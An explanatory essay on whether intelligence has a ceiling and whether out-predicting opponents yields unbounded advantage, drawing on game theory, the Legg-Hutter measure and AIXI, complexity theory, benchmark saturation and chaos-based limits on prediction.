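# Whether intelligence has an upper bound, and whether predicting other agents gives unlimited advantage

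## What would it mean for intelligence to have an upper bound?

An upper bound on intelligence would be a point past which being cleverer no longer helps an agent do better. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. One argument for a bound starts from problems that stay the same however clever the solver is, while an argument against it starts from opponents, who can change in response to the agent.

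Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the usual example of a problem that stays the same. Discover's *How human brains outwit supercomputers* points out that the game has no luck or hidden information, so a computer can check every possible outcome and choose the perfect move. A ten-year-old who has learnt a handful of rules can also play perfectly, and no machine will ever beat them. The game has a ceiling, a level of performance that no agent can exceed, however intelligent. The ceiling argument extends this to every other problem. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and each problem has a best solution, then an agent that has found all the best solutions cannot become more intelligent.

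Mahoney (2008) gives a version of the argument in a mailing-list message, *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which a program writes a better version of itself. Mahoney imagined a program that makes randomly altered copies of itself and plays chess against them, with the loser deleted each time. After many rounds the survivors play very well. But at some point they may solve chess completely, perhaps by proving that best play always ends in a draw, and "then no more improvement is possible." Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, cites this message and generalizes the point, arguing that intelligence can be measured only relative to the problems it allows an agent to solve.

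The opponent argument starts from poker, where the best way to play a hand depends on the cards and on how the other player bets, which in turn depends on what that player believes. A cleverer opponent is therefore a harder problem. On this view, hard problems can't run out, because agents create more of them as they become more intelligent, and a player with a better opponent model (a representation of how another agent chooses, used to predict its next move) can always win more. *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research* lists risk management, agent modelling, unreliable information and deception among the things a poker player must handle, and reports that the search methods behind strong chess programs do not help in poker.

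Poker players tend to find the opponent argument natural. Crocker, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, drew on years of play, including six months as a professional, to call poker "a pure zero-sum contest of minds" in which clear-headed players quickly punish every superstition and emotional attachment. His experience supports the narrower claim that sound players profit from muddled ones. It doesn't establish whether a very sound player would keep profiting by becoming even sounder.

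Even in a game with a limit on how well one can play, the best move can depend on the opponent. Sandberg (1998), in *Re: A possible limitation for a SI*, observed that a chess master also judges the other player and picks the gambit most likely to draw a mistake. Perfect play secures the result that the rules allow against anyone, but it may not be the best way to beat a weak player. Sandberg also suggested, however, that a superintelligence (SI), a system far beyond people at nearly all mental work, might need so much data to predict the important things that it would settle for educated guesses not much more advanced than ours.

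### Why the answer matters for AI risk

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume ample headroom, meaning a large gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. If there were little headroom in the tasks that decide who holds power (strategy, persuasion, research), a superintelligence would resemble a large number of very able people working fast. That might still be dangerous, but in a more familiar way. If the opponent argument is right, people could not rely on such a limit in any contest with machines, because a more intelligent machine could keep turning its intelligence into gains that leave people worse off.

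Showing that intelligence has a ceiling does little to settle this, since the ceiling may be very high. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, doubted that humans are already close to the best achievable performance at reaching their goals, but could not rule it out. Yampolskiy answers his own argument by saying that the limits may be so far beyond practical reach that nobody would notice them during a rapid rise in machine intelligence. *Limits of superintelligence*, a forum post, claims that whatever comes out of runaway self-improvement will still "run circles around the combined brainpower of humanity." The post allows one exception, which is that a world with many agents of comparable ability might be much harder to predict, and that could limit the damage any one of them can do. This complicates the opponent argument, because opponents who give an agent more uses for intelligence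 may also reduce how much it benefits from each use.

There are limits on speed as well as on quality. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates agents that advance through a tree of technologies by testing hypotheses, some productive and some not. Even an agent with unlimited foresight cannot finish sooner than the number of required tests multiplied by the time one test takes. The intelligent agent's lead over an agent that picks at random also depends on what counts as finishing, so the benefit of intelligence cannot be measured here until that is defined. The lead looks larger if measurement stops early, because the intelligent agent does the productive tests first. If both agents had to test every hypothesis, including the useless ones, their total times would converge.

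### Four things that "intelligence" may name

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which different writers attach to at least four quantities.

An upper bound on intelligence may mean a maximum score on a bounded scale. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) gathered definitions from psychologists, who variously stressed learning from experience, solving new problems and adapting to new situations, and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To measure this ability, they had each environment give rewards and required that the total never exceed 1. The maximum is therefore an assumption they made to keep the sums finite, not an empirical finding. Even on a fixed scale, the ranking of two agents can depend on how long they are observed. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent acts at random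 and receives half the available reward on average at every step. The other receives none for the first 100 steps, all of it from then until step 5,000, and half after that. The random agent is ahead over the first 100 steps, the other is far ahead over 5,000, and in the long run the two are equally successful at each step.

Other writers measure intelligence by the hardest problem an agent can solve. To avoid the trouble with chess, Mahoney proposed having programs factor larger and larger numbers, a test that can always be made harder. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on an investor's blog, goes further and would replace talk about intelligence with the mathematical study of how hard problems are. As Mahoney saw, the weakness of the factoring test is that nobody has proved factoring is hard. People suspect that it is, because so many have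 tried and failed to find a fast method. An agent that succeeds has shown only that it is somewhat better than the people who failed.

A third usage of "intelligence" refers to how efficiently an agent learns, regardless of the level it reaches. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) designed a test with an unscored practice phase and a scored evaluation phase, and let the agent decide when to switch. They considered scoring improvement directly, but saw that an agent could then be rated the most intelligent by playing as badly as possible at first and normally afterward.

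Finally, intelligence could be measured by the advantage an agent gains over others, which would make it a relation between agents. The forum post *more on predicting agents* suggests that one agent can have a decisive advantage over another if it can predict the other but the other can't predict it. A commenter replied that by this standard nothing is smarter than a true random number generator, which is clearly not intelligent. That seems to be a valid objection to the definition, but it leaves open how much an agent gains from being hard to predict, which game theory can partly answer.

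A bound on one of these quantities need not bound another. If an exam has a top mark of 100 and only the best candidate gets a job, someone who scores 99 can get the job while someone who scores 98 gets nothing. The maximum mark doesn't limit the salary, and the marks don't show how long each candidate studied. Hutter made the same point about his bounded scale when he wrote that a tiny difference in score could decide who survives among agents near the top. He compared this to races decided by split seconds, but admitted that the analogy was weak.

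### Matching pennies

The rest of the subject needs a few terms from game theory, and one very small game is enough to introduce them. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) takes a coin from the other (the evader). If they differ, the evader takes a coin from the matcher. These are the matcher's winnings:

| | Evader shows heads | Evader shows tails |
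|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

The evader's winnings are the same numbers with the signs reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing. "Always show heads" is a strategy, and so is "show heads six times in ten, at random"; game theorists call a strategy that sets probabilities in this way a mixed strategy. Let the matcher show heads with probability *p* and the evader with probability *q*, each choosing independently. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Subtracting the probability that they differ gives the matcher's average winnings per round:

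(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

If the matcher sets *p* to one half, the first bracket is zero, so the average winnings are zero whatever the evader does. The evader can secure the same result by setting *q* to one half. Neither can guarantee more than zero, so zero is the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. Tossing the coin fairly is the equilibrium strategy here, meaning that it guarantees at least the value against any opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value if the players can randomise. The guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, or to situations where both sides can profit.

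Suppose the evader shows heads 60% of the time. The second bracket becomes 0.2, and the matcher does best by always showing heads, which earns an average of 0.2 coins per round. "Always heads" is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses to a best response, beyond the value of the game. The evader's exploitability is 0.2, and a fair coin's is zero.

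A matcher who keeps tossing a fair coin is guaranteed to break even on average, but can't do better even against the careless evader. To do better, the matcher has to act on an opponent model (here the estimate that *q* is 0.6) and give up that guarantee. "Always heads" has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and an evader who notices it will show tails every time.

The University of Manchester's *The reason we lose at games* reports that in many situations people do not play equilibrium strategies, so real opponents are often exploitable. But it adds that their choices can look random or chaotic, and a matcher can profit only from habits it detects.

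### Three senses of "unbounded advantage"

With this game in hand it is easier to see what someone might mean by saying that the better predictor has an unbounded advantage.

Unlimited advantage might mean that there is no limit to the gain from a single encounter. This is false in matching pennies, where a matcher who could read the evader's mind would win only one coin per round. In a hand of poker between two players, neither can win more than the other has on the table. Fixed stakes limit the gain however good the prediction is. War and business don't have fixed stakes, and the possible gain there depends on what the parties have to lose, which we can't learn from the theory of a small game.

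They might mean that gains add up without limit over many encounters. This can be true even when more intelligence would bring no further gain. The evader who favours heads loses about 200 coins in 1,000 rounds and about 200,000 in a million, provided that the money and the habit both last. The total grows because the number of rounds grows. The matcher only needs to notice that heads comes up more often. If the evader's choices really are independent draws at 60%, no opponent model, however sophisticated, will raise the matcher's average gain above a fifth of a coin per round.

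Or they might mean that the contest between predictors has no last step. *more on predicting agents* offers a simple model in which one agent chooses its actions by a polynomial (an expression such as 3*x*² + *x*, whose degree is its highest power) of degree *k*, and an observer can represent polynomials up to degree *j*. The observer can in principle predict the agent perfectly if *j* is greater than *k*, but will mostly be wrong if *j* is smaller. The agent can escape a successful observer by moving to a higher degree, and the observer can catch up by doing the same. There is no highest degree, so this can continue forever.

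Suppose an evader in matching pennies uses such a polynomial to choose between heads and tails. The contest still has no last step, but neither player can win more than one coin per round. If the two sides overtake each other at regular intervals, their gains may roughly cancel even as both work harder and harder. Inferring an unlimited gain from an endless contest requires further premises about the stakes and about one side staying ahead. The opponent argument is most persuasive in showing that the contest has no last step, while the worry about AI is usually about the size of the gain.

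Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is a more general measure of how complicated a pattern is than polynomial degree. A sequence of a million coins that alternв between heads and tails has very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a million fair tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, and Schaul and colleagues trace the reason to the halting problem, the fact that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A predictor that has found one pattern in its opponent's choices therefore has no general way to check whether a simpler one underlies it.

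## Is intelligence limited by the difficulty of the problems there are to solve?

Written out in full, the ceiling argument runs like this:

1. An agent's intelligence is its ability to solve problems.
2. Every problem has a best possible level of performance.
3. An agent that already performs at that level cannot improve on that problem.
4. There is a fixed stock of problems, so some agent could in principle reach the best level on all of them.
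5. Therefore some agent could be so intelligent that no other could be more so.

Solved games support the second and third premises. Yampolskiy's example is checkers (draughts), which has about 500 billion billion possible positions. In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved it, and that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A more intelligent opponent can therefore do no better than draw against a perfect checkers program.

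The second premise may not hold outside such games. Suppose a player names a whole number *n* and receives 1 − 1/*n* dollars. A larger number always pays more, but no number pays a full dollar, so the winnings have a limit but there is no best move. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, avoid this problem by assuming that the agent has finitely many actions, that rewards stay between 0 and 1, and that later rewards count for less and less. Under these assumptions, every environment has a best strategy.

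The fourth premise is the doubtful one. Nobody has a list of all problems, and it isn't clear what it would mean to be best at all of them, since getting better at one may make an agent worse at another. The most serious attempt to define this is a formula that adds up an agent's performance across every environment a computer could simulate.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the formula as

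Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything seen, done and received so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of the paper's examples the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar by guessing how many heads will come up.
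- E contains every environment that a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

The halving rewards agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial of degree four also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. According to the paper, 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

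The score is a weighted sum of values of V, and it lies between 0 and 1. Each V is between 0 and 1 because rewards are never negative and never total more than 1. The weights add up to no more than 1, which follows from a theorem about codes in which no program is the beginning of another. Leike and Hutter, using a slightly different version of the measure, point out that no agent scores exactly 0 or exactly 1, because the set includes an environment that always gives full reward and one that never gives any, whatever the agent does.

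AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest score. It starts by giving each environment its weight from the formula. After every observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted that observation. It then calculates each action's expected reward across every environment that remains possible, and takes the action with the highest. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.

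AIXI scores highest because it maximizes the same weighted sum that the formula calculates. *Universal Intelligence* states that the measure was derived from an ordering Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. The existence of a perfect scorer therefore follows from how the scale was defined, and isn't evidence that the world is running out of problems to solve.

The formula mostly rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher because the table helps a little on almost every task.

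### Hutter's world of chess

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asked whether this maximum would rule out an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagined worlds whose inhabitants do nothing but play one game. In a world of noughts and crosses, agents soon learn to play perfectly, and faster computers give them nothing more to learn.

A world of chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He noted that it is easy to design a game that no computer made from the whole accessible universe could play perfectly. In such worlds, agents can keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it.

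It is hard to say how fast chess programs are improving as they approach perfect play, because the answer depends on the scale. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best existing program, with 1 for a perfect player. As *I* goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the gains get smaller. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and a perfect player would score infinity. Hutter found the first scale more natural, because a program at 0.999 does not seem vastly more intelligent than one at 0.99. But chess itself doesn't determine which scale to use. The second would suit someone who cares about how rarely a program errs, since each tenfold increase in score cuts the remaining shortfall to a tenth.

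Hutter thought the real world was vastly richer than chess, possibly without limit, and accepted that a scale of intelligence suited to it might have no upper end.

### What a maximum score leaves open

A maximum score does not establish the fourth premise. Suppose there is an endless list of tasks, each harder than the one before, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first agent solves only the first task, the second agent solves the first two, and so on. Their scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the tenth agent scores about 0.999. No score reaches 1, even though the tasks never run out and each agent is better than the one before. If each task counted for one point, the same agents would score 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit.

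The Legg-Hutter measure is similar. Leike and Hutter show that no program reaches AIXI's score, which is the measure's upper limit, but that programs can get arbitrarily close to it, for example by storing a table of what AIXI would do in the first million steps. There is therefore no most intelligent program, because for every program there is another that scores higher. Near the limit, improvements in score are tiny, but they may still have large effects.

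The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of language, because the language affects the length of the shortest description. Computer scientists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs. For Kolmogorov complexity alone, the choice hardly matters, because a translator program of fixed length converts one language into another. Leike and Hutter proved that it does matter for AIXI. They constructed a language in which one environment has a very short description. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An AIXI that starts from this language obeys the rule, however foolish, unless it expects almost no reward from obeying.

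This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary language. Any program, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but report that an attempt to define a natural one failed.

Even the gaps between scores may reflect the language. In another of their examples, the agent's first action leads permanently to either full reward or zero reward, and the language gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent then scores below 0.001 or above 0.999. An agent in the lower group is far below the maximum score, but it could move to the upper group by changing only its first action.

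"Best at everything" has no meaning until someone decides how much each problem counts. Under one standard that avoids such weights, an agent is better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this standard never ranks one agent above another, because for any strategy they can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a rival.

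Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, also objects that simple environments dominate the score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An environment of 100 bits can contribute at most 2^(−100), or roughly one part in 10^30. Two agents could therefore have scores too close for any practical test to tell apart, even if one could do something complicated and valuable that the other could not.

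Alexander's alternative is to treat environments as voters. Each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and a mathematical rule turns the infinitely many votes into a verdict. This avoids squeezing ability into a number, but the verdict still depends on the rule. When environments can punish, he noticed, it should also depend on one's attitude to risk. An agent that stops once it has earned enough may look more or less intelligent than the same agent carrying on, depending on how much the judge minds losses. (Hibbard's measure, which uses a hierarchy of environments, is a different attempt.)

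### Harder problems never run out

Solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty, if difficulty means the number of steps a computer needs. Hartmanis and Stearns proved this in 1965, and the result is now known as the time hierarchy theorem. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*², where *n* is the length of the input.

The proof, leaving out some bookkeeping, uses a question about programs. Given the text of a program, does that program answer "no" within *n*² steps when it receives its own text as input? Suppose a program always answered this question correctly within *n*² steps. If it is given its own text and answers "yes", it is wrong, because it did not answer "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because the correct answer was "yes". So no such program can exist. Anyone can still find the answer by running the given program for *n*²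 steps and looking at the result, but this takes somewhat longer than *n*² steps. The same construction works for *n*³, *n*⁴ and so on, so there is no hardest level.

The fourth premise is therefore false if it covers every solvable problem. Yampolskiy appeals to the same fact in answering the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had objected that better performance will never make undecidable problems (those that no program can solve) decidable. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence needn't solve those, and that "plenty of solvable problems exists at all levels of difficulty." The Legg-Hutter set of environments also has no upper limit on complexity, so even the theory with the best-known maximum for intelligence includes endless problems.

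But it is unclear whether anyone would want these problems solved, since the question in the proof exists only to defeat fast programs. The obvious way to answer it is to run the given program and wait, which takes time and a powerful computer rather than insight. An endless supply of such problems would give an agent endless uses for computing time but little use for intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* similarly warns that an environment can be immensely complex and still give full reward whatever the agent does, in which case the simplest agent does as well as AIXI.

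Mathematics is a better candidate for an endless source of problems worth solving. No program can decide every question about whole numbers, and mathematicians want answers to many of these questions. But an endless supply of theorems doesn't show that later ones will be as useful as earlier ones. The ceiling argument could survive as the weaker claim that agents will eventually run out of problems worth much effort. That claim depends on what agents value and what the world contains, so a theorem about computing time can't settle it.

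### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wanted a definition of intelligence that could be used to compare machines with each other and with people. ARC Prize, the organization that runs his puzzle tests, summarizes his definition on its *ARC-AGI* page as "the efficiency of skill-acquisition on unknown tasks."

There can be a limit to how efficiently a system learns even when the supply of problems is unlimited. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and then disputes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio (of experience into skill) with "an optimality bound." Chollet compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. By Towell's account, Chollet believes that people are already close to the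 optimum. He also thinks that people can use tools to get most of the advantages machines will have, such as speed and perfect recall.

Part of this has good mathematical support. Towell identifies the optimum with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. When a fixed program generates the sequence being predicted, the method's total number of errors has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest such program. As Leike and Hutter explain, changing the programming language shifts this limit only by a constant, whereas the same change can make AIXI, an idealized agent based on Solomonoff induction, perform very badly. The concept of an optimal predictor is therefore more robust than that of an optimal agent. But this doesn't show that humans are close to the optimum, which would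 require evidence about people.

An essay from the Foresight Institute defends a limit on another kind of efficiency, intelligence per computing operation. It imagines a person in a closed room running an AI program by hand. If better programming could raise the intelligence per operation without limit, the person could eventually keep up with a conversation in real time, which is absurd. The conclusion seems right for any fixed set of tasks, because even a perfect program must take some steps. But in 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some solvable problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves one of them, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. This contradicts what the essay calls our instinct, which is to expect an optimal algorithm for any well-defined problem.

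Even if an agent's efficiency is limited, it can also get better results by using more resources. An engine can't turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into motion, but a vehicle with more fuel can still go further. Similarly, an agent that learns no more from each example than a person does could learn more overall by seeing a million times as many examples.

The first of Towell's three objections to Chollet relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning method beats every other across all possible problems. He argues that human intelligence suits the problems our ancestors faced and is bound to be worse at others. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem averages over problems with no structure at all, which nobody faces. People could be close to the best possible learners for the problems that do arise.

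His next objection is more persuasive. He says people can consider only about seven items at once, and that a notebook doesn't remove this limit because it stores facts without helping the reader see how 500 of them interact. He cites AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold, which found patterns too large for human working memory. But AlphaFold learnt from a large collection of known protein structures, so its success doesn't show that it converts experience into skill more efficiently than a biologist does, which is what Chollet's ratio measures. An agent can therefore surpass people at something important without being better on that ratio.

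Finally, Towell argues that people clever enough to build machines they can't understand or steer aren't near-optimal in any sense that includes survival. This objection is irrelevant to Chollet's ratio, which concerns how well people learn. People may learn superbly and still use what they learn unwisely.

Both sides have also relied on test results that are now out of date. Towell concedes to Chollet that people score about 85% on ARC, the puzzles Chollet designed to measure this ability, and that AI systems do much worse. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. This removes one piece of evidence that people are specially good learners, but it doesn't show that the model is a better learner, since the score doesn't account for how much experience went into its training.

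### Computational complexity and diminishing returns

Another argument against very powerful AI is that many useful problems are too hard to compute. Every known method of finding an exact answer to them becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. According to the argument, which the essayist Gwern sets out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, most tasks that matter are hard in this way, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals can. The rewards for doing so are also only slightly larger and make little difference in the long run.

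Gwern traces much of this to the writer Ramez Naam. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes effort proportional to *N*². An AI twice as capable as its human designers could then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4 times theirs, which is 70% of its own. Gwern replies that the AI could design a mind with 100% of its own intelligence by copying itself. The calculation also holds effort fixed, while an AI could use more computers or take longer.

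Most of Gwern's other replies concern the gap between theory and practice. Results about hard problems usually describe exact answers in the worst case, but an agent normally needs only a good answer in a typical case. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. An agent can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put markings on the floor so that robots needn't recognize their surroundings. Even if people and machines face the same barrier, the machines may get much further before reaching it.

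This refutes the claim that complexity theory guarantees weak AI. But the route example also supports the ceiling argument. If an existing route is within 0.0474% of the best, no intelligence can shorten it by more than that. Good approximations make hard problems manageable because they come close to the best solution, which can also leave very little room for improvement.

The value of a small improvement depends on the circumstances. Gwern points out that a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a major advantage from cutting its costs by 1% or 2%. He also notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a house mouse, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. He doubts that intelligence rises in proportion, yet humans have transformed the planet. The comparison is suggestive, but it is a poor measure of the effect of intelligence because humans also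 had hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Yampolskiy's counterexample is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, in which each term is also smaller than the last, but the total eventually exceeds any given number. It grows very slowly, passing 5 after 83 terms and 10 only after 12,367. An agent whose improvements followed this pattern would have no upper bound, but it might improve too slowly for its rivals to notice for a long time.

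Felten, writing on the Princeton CITP blog, found diminishing returns in the history of computer chess. Elo ratings predict the results of chess games from the difference between the two players' ratings. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the quality of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, while the ratings of the best programs rose roughly in a straight line. If the rate at which machines improved similarly depended on the logarithm of their intelligence, intelligence after time *T* would grow like *T* log *T*. This is only slightly faster than a straight line, so there would be no intelligence explosion. But *T* log *T* grows without limit, so Felten's argument is about the speed of improvement and doesn't support a ceiling on intelligence.

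The line is straight partly because of the choice of scale. Under the Elo formula, each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the players' expected scores by ten. The table shows how a program scores against an opponent whose strength stays the same.

| Lead in rating | Points scored for each point of the opponent's | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
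| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If the rating rises steadily, the second column grows exponentially and the third levels off just below 100%. Felten called the rating the natural measure of skill in chess. For someone who wants to beat a particular opponent, the share of points may be more natural, and further gains in it soon become negligible. We can't tell from the chess ratings whether more intelligence keeps helping until we know which of these quantities matters.

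### When a test runs out

Confusion can also arise when a score stops rising because the test has no harder questions left. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. Epoch later corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

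The maximum score here is 43 problems because somebody chose to include that many. The system that reached it had not solved every problem in mathematics, and a later system with twice the ability would get the same score. But the rapid rise in scores suggests that the best score in 2025 was far below what was possible, since a limit on ability near that level would have stopped the rise.

Some tests have no maximum score. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would take to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. But estimating a long time horizon requires long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier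 AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours and warns that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. If the published figures stopped rising at this point, we couldn't tell whether the models had stopped improving.

A fixed test may not measure everything a capable agent can do. It can also give a perfect score to an agent that has only memorized the answers, as Alexander proved for his simplified agents. For any agent and any single predictable environment, there is another agent that earns exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions from a list, ignoring everything it observes. A perfect score therefore needn't show that an agent could do anything else.

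### How much headroom is there in chess?

Chess doesn't depend on a test designer to supply hard questions, but nobody has solved the game, so we can't say directly how far the best players are from perfect. We can measure the gap between people and machines. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with a rating of 3358 for Komodo, which he considered probably the strongest program in 2016. Given the 476-point gap, Komodo would be expected to score 94% against Carlsen. If each game had a winner, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. These figures are approximate, because people and programs mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. They do show that it was possible to play considerably better than the best human, but they don't show how much better is possible, because programs may also be far from perfect.

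A handicap measures the headroom more concretely, as the number of pawns the stronger side can start without and still break even. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five, each side starts with material worth 39 pawns, excluding the king. Suppose a perfect player could give the world champion two pawns and still score half the points. Two pawns are only about a twentieth of the starting material, but a lead of that size is usually enough for a strong player to win, so the perfect player would probably win most games played without the handicap.

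A small gap can have such a large effect partly because a narrow win counts as much as a crushing one, and partly because players have many chances to make mistakes. Suppose one player makes a losing mistake on one move in 20 and another on one move in 200. They are nearly equal on any single move, since 95% of the first player's moves are sound and 99.5% of the second's are. But over 40 moves, the first has only a 13% chance of avoiding every losing mistake, while the second has an 82% chance.

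A small lead in skill matters less as both players approach perfect play, because it decides most games only when the weaker player still makes mistakes often enough to lose by them. If both players made a losing mistake only once in 10,000 moves, each would have a more than 99% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. Halving that error rate would be a real improvement in play but would change almost no results.

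## How far does the unpredictability of the world limit a greater intelligence?

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, most agents have to act on guesses about what will happen next, and some events may be impossible to predict at any level of intelligence. People reach the ceiling on performance in noughts and crosses because the game is easy. They could also be near the ceiling in a task so unpredictable that nobody does it well. If business, war and politics are tasks of this kind, a superintelligence would do little better at them than people do, even though there are always more hard problems to solve.

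### A pinball after twelve bounces

The clearest limits on prediction come from chaos. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starts soon lead to quite different outcomes. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked out how many bounces anyone could predict for a pinball moving between three round disks set in a triangle at the top of the table. His table is flat and frictionless, which makes the ball easier to predict than it would be on a real table.

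Suppose the ball approaches a disk of radius *R* along a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance *b*.

1. The ball hits the disk at an angle θ to the surface's perpendicular, where *b* = *R* sin θ.
2. If *b* is wrong by a small amount *e*, then θ is wrong by *e*/(*R* cos θ). A cosine never exceeds 1, so this is at least *e*/*R*.
3. The ball leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line it came in on, so its new direction is wrong by at least 2*e*/*R*.
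4. Over the distance *L* to the next disk, the error in position grows to at least 2*Le*/*R*.

Heninger takes *R* as 2 cm and *L* as 5 cm, so 2*L*/*R* is 5 and each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After twelve bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres, would then be at least 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss the disk altogether.

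An error of size *e* takes log(*R*/*e*)/log 5 bounces to grow as large as the disk's radius, *R*. Measuring a thousand times more accurately therefore delays this by only log 1,000/log 5, or about 4.3, bounces, however accurate the original measurement was.

| Error at the start | Bounce at which the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 4th |
| A thousand times smaller | 8th |
| A million times smaller (the width of an atom) | 12th |

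Heninger argues that nobody can position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. That seems to overstate how much the principle limits precision for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation for an 80-gram ball, quantum uncertainty would still allow predicting about 22 bounces. But the ball and the disks consist of vibrating atoms, so 12 is a reasonable practical limit. The correction hardly affects his argument, because making the smallest possible error about ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

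*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports similar results for other systems. One is a number *x* that becomes *x*² − 1.9 every second. If the starting value is wrong by 10^(−10), predictions are useful for 49 seconds. Making the error a million times smaller extends this to 74 seconds. The paper also mentions weather researchers' conclusion that local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days, whatever data or instruments become available. It therefore concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

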